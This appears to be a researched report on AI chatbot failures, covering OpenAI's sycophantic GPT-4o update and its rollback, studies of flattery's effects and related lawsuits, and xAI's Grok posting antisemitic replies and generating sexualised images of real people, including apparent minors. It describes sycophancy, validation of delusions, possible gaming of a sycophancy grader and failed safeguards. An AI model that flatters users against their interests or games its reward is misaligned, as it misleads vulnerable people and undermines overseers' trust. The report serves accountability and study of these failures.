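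The operators also had different incentives. Tay and Galactica were experiments that few people depended on, so they were easy to withdraw. Microsoft needed Bing to look trustworthy beside Google. MyCity had no competitor, and Adams had presented it as proof that the city was leading in AI. Closing it would have meant admitting a mistake, but his successor could present the closure as a saving.

The city could have taken the chatbot offline in April 2024, tested it on common legal questions and restored it one subject at a time. The official pages it drew on would have remained available, and by summer 2025 it was receiving only about 35 questions a day. Both facts weaken any argument by the technology office that closing the chatbot would have deprived thousands of people of useful answers.

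## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI said the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI restored an earlier version within days, whereas New York City left MyCity running for almost two years after reporters exposed its errors. But the restored version was also too flattering, and it stayed in use for months.

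### How user ratings train a chatbot

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Engineers first train it on ideal replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the system scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Engineers decide how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

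A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are useful. But people can only rate what they notice, and they usually do it straight away. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up, then see the business fail a year later. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which novices solved problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots, and mostly did not notice how the flattery affected the answers. One participant called the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted their mistaken theory, and a thumbs-down given for that reason would train a model to agree with mistakes.

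An invented example shows how such ratings can change a chatbot. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The total depends on how much each signal counts:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
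| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Three changes that each move 15 points of weight would look harmless if engineers tested them one at a time. Together they give the flattering reply the top score, and training then makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI's teams reached a simpler conclusion, that they had given too much weight to the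 exchanges users liked. Neither account gives the weights. Facebook had made a similar mistake in 2018, when it treated a long comment as a sign that a post was worth promoting.

### What the tests showed before launch

OpenAI put the new version through its usual checks, with these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users liked the new version |
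| Conversations with expert testers | Some said it felt "slightly off" |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None existed |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test of these, users preferred the replies of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

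This was weak evidence that HH was better for its users, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure the same kind of ratings that HH was trained on.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. According to the Times, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, some staff had identified the problem before the launch.

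OpenAI had other reasons to look for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged flattery. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The company's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the method was available. Even a crude test, such as giving the model a few hundred bad plans and counting how many it praised, might have caught the update's flattery.

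Managers had to weigh good test results against the unease of some expert testers, who had no measurements to support it. They launched the update because users had liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". The harm was partly due to the lack of a test for flattery and partly due to the company's decision to overrule the testers' warning.

### Five days in April

The rollout and its reversal took less than a week:

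| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | All users have the update, and Altman announces that it has improved "both intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback is complete, about 24 hours after it began |

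Users had complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported more serious cases, in which the chatbot supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI's first fix was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Engineers can edit these in minutes because the model needs no retraining. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

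OpenAI could react quickly partly because the flattery was obvious to anyone, unlike the MyCity chatbot's false legal advice. Milder flattery might not have caused a protest.

### The version that came back

The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI called its replies "more balanced", but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because removing more of the flattery that way would also have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

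OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but later acknowledged that such edits have less effect than changes in training. In the week of the rollback, experts had told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements but that a full solution would need bigger changes in how companies train their models.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests, engineers scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In an early A/B test on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

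After the April update, OpenAI took five days to undo the worst of the problem and about 15 weeks to release a model that measured as less sycophantic than the one it had restored. The measured improvement may overstate the real one, because a model trained to lower a sycophancy score may partly learn to satisfy the grader. The results on real conversations are more convincing than those on fixed prompts, but OpenAI graded both. The card does not compare GPT-5 with HH, the withdrawn version, so it does not show how much worse HH was.

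OpenAI later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users complained that it was too formal. It promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to the announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on its developer forum. The developer who wrote the post was already annoyed to find "Great question!" in replies.

An outside comparison found no general improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, described 30 decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, each time stating which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Neither this imbalance nor measures of flattery and agreement showed a significant trend after 2024. These results are compatible with OpenAI's figures, since one company can improve while the average stays the same,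 and a model can stop flattering users but still mostly list reasons to do what they already want.

### How flattery affects people's judgement

Two large sets of experiments reached different conclusions about whether flattery by chatbots matters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them got a version that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got one that did not. On a seven-point scale, the first group ended up about one point more convinced that they were right, and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. Two experiments in which 1,605 people read replies about imaginary conflicts found larger effects.

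The same work tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared people who had talked to a chatbot with people who had not. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Before deciding, they said which way they were leaning. If flattery pushes people to extremes, a chat should make those leaning towards giving a little give even less, and those leaning towards giving a lot give more. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for users' leanings than against them. Yet the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts asked beforehand, 82%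 had expected it to grow.

When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people's choices were no closer together than they were without a chat. So flattery did harm by cancelling the benefit of the information in the chatbot's answers.

The results are more consistent than they first appear. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, and Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the franker of two chatbots led to less one-sided choices. The studies also covered different topics, and people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment exercise. Neither team studied people with delusions or people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

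Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn to discount flattery. In their data, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tested a similar idea in a simulation of perfectly rational users. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them, but not by how much, were much less likely to become convinced of something false than those who suspected nothing. They were still convinced more often than when the chatbot simply made random errors. Discounting seems to work only as well as the user's estimate of how flattering the chatbot is, and an unannounced update such as HH suddenly makes that estimate wrong.

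The teams also disagree about whether people want flattery, which affects how far ratings can be trusted as a training signal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports that people in the live conversations rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could be true if people enjoy some flattery but tire of more. But HH did well in OpenAI's A/B test and then disgusted many users when OpenAI released it to everyone, so a company can't assume that ratings will reveal when a chatbot is too flattering.

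### Users in distress

OpenAI knew little about its most vulnerable users in spring 2025. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York, for example, that he was living in a computer simulation.

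OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of scale that October. The numbers of people are calculated from the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported:

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
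| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because many people in any large population are ill or suicidal. They are also uncertain, and OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change them a great deal. If the detection method wrongly flagged only 0.03% of all users for psychosis or mania, it would produce 240,000 false alarms, more than 40% of the reported total.

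The company also reported that a version of GPT-5 released on October 3 responded much better than earlier ones. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies about severe mental illness, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

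In an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, only 27% of replies from the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards, compared with 92% from the October version. OpenAI had introduced the August version as far less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but a lower sycophancy score had evidently not made it safe for someone in a manic episode. According to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement.

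Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also behaved worst in long conversations.

### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their son had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died on April 11, two weeks before the April 25 update, so the case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI withdrew. After the suit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to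 make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

Seven more suits followed on November 6, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that tracks corporate misconduct. The site also lists an October 2026 suit in which eight US states accuse OpenAI of harming children and misleading their parents.

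In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By August the court had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In a separate federal case about a murder-suicide, OpenAI argued that the family was improperly suing twice over the same events. The judge let the case continue but did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

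Chat logs give these courts unusually good evidence of what the product told each person, but not of what would have happened without it. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but loneliness may likewise have led them to use it more.

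### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users protested that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though developers could still use it in their own products.

OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted it, because most users do not pay and so could not choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people making their own replacements. OpenAI had removed HH in a day, when hardly anyone had grown attached to it. By August GPT-4o had become what Collingridge called entrenched, and correcting it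 meant taking away something people had come to rely on.

Some of what they valued was probably harmless or even helpful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found that some worried constant validation encouraged bad decisions, while others were comforted by it. OpenAI says the protests led it to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer. This change did not necessarily bring back the old flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found GPT-5.2 more useful and more enjoyable than GPT-4o, and its advice brought their choices closer together at least as much as GPT-4o's did.

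But the commercial pressure that had favoured HH remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year. HH had also done well at bringing users back, which OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

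### Promised changes in later system cards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other tests, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try new models early. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B test results were good.

The new tests are the most visible of these changes. Three months after the promise, the GPT-5 card reported sycophancy scores. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, and LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025) reported that both appeared again with the next model in November. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in conversations like those of real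 users. The card for an August 2026 update includes mental health tests with simulated users, which can cover a whole conversation, and the company's first separate tests for users under 18.

More tests have not always meant better results. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found no improvement in that model's scores for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Thezvi also objected that the tests only check whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules, which a reply can follow while still encouraging a bad decision.

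OpenAI's promise to block launches is much harder to check. A system card describes a model that the company released, so it cannot show whether OpenAI has ever held back a model because its expert testers were uneasy.

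## Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in public twice within six months. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler on X, the social network xAI owned, after an accidental change to its instructions. xAI switched off the chatbot's replies within a day of the change. In December 2025 and January 2026, X users used Grok to turn photos of real people, some of them children, into sexualised images. xAI took about two weeks to bring the images under control on Grok's public X account, and much longer on its separate app and website.

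### The July 2025 update

Users can mention Grok's account in a post on X, and the chatbot replies in public. xAI publishes the system prompt for these replies. Over the July 4 weekend it added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok. The update mistakenly restored old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts, according to the company's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said this made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Grok could therefore end up agreeing with hostile posts in a conversation, much as Tay had picked up antisemitic claims from Twitter users in 2016.

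The faulty code was live for 16 hours. On July 8, xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). It paused Grok's replies that evening. In its July 12 apology, xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and would publish the new system prompt (quoted in KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

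xAI also said in its apology that the cause was independent of the language model behind Grok. On the same day, Musk wrote that hours of work on Grok's standing instructions had not been enough, and blamed "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). Both statements could be true if the old instructions triggered a tendency the model had learned from its training text. The tendency would then have remained after xAI deleted the code, until the company trained a better model.

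xAI does not appear to have said what tests it ran before the update. Giving the new version a few hundred hostile conversations and reading its replies would probably have exposed the fault.

*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* describes two similar failures at the company earlier that year. In February an engineer told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. Later an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide". xAI then promised to monitor Grok constantly, stop employees from changing the system prompt without permission and publish the prompt. Those controls did little to prevent the July failure, because the harmful instructions came in through other code, where publishing the system prompt does not help outsiders find them.

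### An image editor for everyone

xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025 that let users of Grok's website generate adult images, including full nudity. In December it made image generation and editing available to all users, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). People could now reply to a stranger's photo on X and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok posted the result in public, where the person's friends and followers could see it.

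The nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests to Grok and 20,000 of its images from December 25 to January 1. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, and that 83% of the users asking for images appeared to be male. Simple requests worked, so users did not need to trick the software.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

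### How many images were sexualised

Three groups estimated the share of sexualised images. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help sort a random sample. AI Forensics counted people in "minimal attire".

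| | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, December 25 to January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days |
| CCDH | 20,000, from December 29 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |

The shares differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so it would also cover a bikini picture that a user requested of himself. None of these methods could show whether the person in an image had consented. But most requests were replies to somebody else's post, so consensual pictures are unlikely to make up most of the total.

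The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample. Scaling this up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, by the method described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, gives about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but the sample doesn't support a minimum that high. Even if CCDH misjudged four in five of these images, more than 4,000 would remain.

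For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were sexual, whereas many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear, so the totals do not measure the same degree of harm. They still show how much faster such images can multiply when a large social network offers the tool to everyone.

### A foreseeable misuse

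Software that undresses people in photos was well known before Grok offered the same function. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, noted in January that it had already fined one such "nudification" site for lacking proper age checks (Ofcom, 2026). Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X went well beyond Grok. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary European code for AI developers, which commits companies to identify risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

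There is little public evidence that X or xAI assessed these risks before opening the editor to everyone. European law requires X to report each year on the risks its service creates. AI Forensics found that X recognised generative AI as a significant source of risk in its reports but did not name Grok. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of X's three annual reports, and in one of them X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

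X may have made a separate assessment that it did not publish. Ofcom explained in a reply to an information request, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, that platforms in Britain must assess their risks but do not have to send it the result unless it asks. It is also not publicly known whether xAI had people try to misuse the image editor before release, or what any such tests found.

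The grok account first attributed the images to "lapses in safeguards", which suggests that xAI had meant to prevent them. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard protections to attract users. In its lawsuit, the state cites published instructions in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. No court has ruled on the allegation. Under either explanation, a tester with one photo of a clothed person could have discovered the problem in minutes.

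This makes the case different from one in which a developer does not know what to look for and a small release can reveal the harm. When a developer already knows about a harm, or could easily find out, it is more useful to ask why it did not act on that knowledge. The July failure falls somewhere between the two, because hostile users had led a chatbot into antisemitism nine years earlier, but xAI did not intend to bring back the old instructions and may not have known it had.

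xAI could reasonably have underestimated the scale of the abuse. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said earlier nudification tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or connection to a large platform. Musk's own post also increased demand. A trial with a few thousand users would have shown how many of them wanted to undress other people, though the people in the photos would still have suffered.

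### Restrictions in steps

| Date | Correction or test |
|---|---|
| December 28, 2025 | Grok's account apologises for a sexualised image of two young girls |
| By January 3, 2026 | The account says xAI is urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards" |
| January 8 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| January 14 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
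| January 20 | AI Forensics reports that the app and website still make sexualised images |
| February 3 | Reuters publishes its tests of the new restrictions |
| June 12 | Press reports describe sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website |

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the second statement. Both it and the first statement are weak evidence of what xAI was doing, because the chatbot writes the replies that Grok's account posts. An apology from the account therefore does not establish that anyone at xAI had investigated.

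Limiting the feature to paying users reduced the number of images but did not change what Grok would generate. Verified users generated 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had continued at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. Virginia argues that the change made the abuse profitable. It probably also deterred some people, since a paid account is easier to trace.

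On January 14, X said that nobody would be able to use Grok's account to edit images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised to block such images by location, according to an AFP report reposted by LexisNexis. AI Forensics found that by January 13 and 14, the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%. This drop is good evidence that X's safeguards had some effect on the public account. But X must have made at least some of the changes before announcing them, so the drop does not measure what the announced block added.

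The block covered Grok's account on X, while the standalone app and website continued to make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that these images were far more explicit than the ones posted on X, and that some of the people in them appeared to be minors. A reporter for The Verge tested the restrictions with photos of himself, and Grok still produced images of him undressed. Its website did not require an account (Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*).

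Nine Reuters reporters then sent Grok requests, some of which stated that the person in the photo did not consent. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that the chatbot still produced sexualized images. It did so for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. The drop could easily be due to chance in tests this small. The reporters chose their requests to probe the restrictions, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. But systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so stronger safeguards were evidently possible.

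In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as Clubic reported in *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Five months after the announced block, xAI had not removed these images, which were of the kind it had promised to prevent. Some may have been old, so their presence does not prove that Grok would still generate new ones.

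### Whether users or the company are responsible

Musk wrote on January 3 that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, has kept to this position. In November 2026 it said that people who try to create such material should face prosecution, and that it reports them to the police and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics".

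xAI has also sued users. Its first case, in July 2026, accused a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). By November it had brought at least three such cases.

A person who asks for an illegal image is responsible for asking, but the company may be responsible too. X's usual defence for illegal posts is that somebody else made them and it can remove them only once it knows about them. In this case, however, the company's own software, Grok, made the image and published it from the company's own account. AI Forensics argues that xAI could not claim to be surprised, because users did not have to get around any protection.

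The plaintiffs in several American lawsuits make a similar argument. They include people who say Grok turned their childhood photos into naked images (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and alleges that X misled the public in January about its new restrictions. Clubic reported that SpaceX, in documents for its stock market listing, had already put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

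### Regulators and the new European ban

Governments reacted within days. France opened an investigation on January 2, Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on January 12, and California began an inquiry on January 14. India, Australia and Brazil also investigated, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*.

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, including before making significant changes to its service, and whether it took proper steps to protect users. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

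Britain's Online Safety Act covers the social network much better than the chatbot. On February 3 Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act generally does not cover pictures a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. The same day, the British privacy regulator opened a separate investigation into X and xAI. On February 6 it became a crime in Britain to create or request intimate images of someone without their consent.

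In February and March, Ofcom's researchers also tested X and Grok with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October 14, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision against X. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, and X fixed this. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator then set aside its inquiry into X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without reaching a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It planned another update before the end of the year.

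The European Commission opened its own proceedings on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is investigating, among other questions, whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The answer could settle much of what is unknown about X's preparations. Vergnolle reports that the case was still undecided on December 3.

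Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The version negotiators agreed in May covers systems sold for making such material and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The second category matters most for Grok, because undressing people is not the purpose of a general chatbot with an image editor.

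Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. She may be right about X, since the law already required the company to assess and reduce such risks. But AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own app and website, where the most explicit images came from. The new ban can cover the app and website, though regulators and courts will first have to decide which safety measures count as reasonable.
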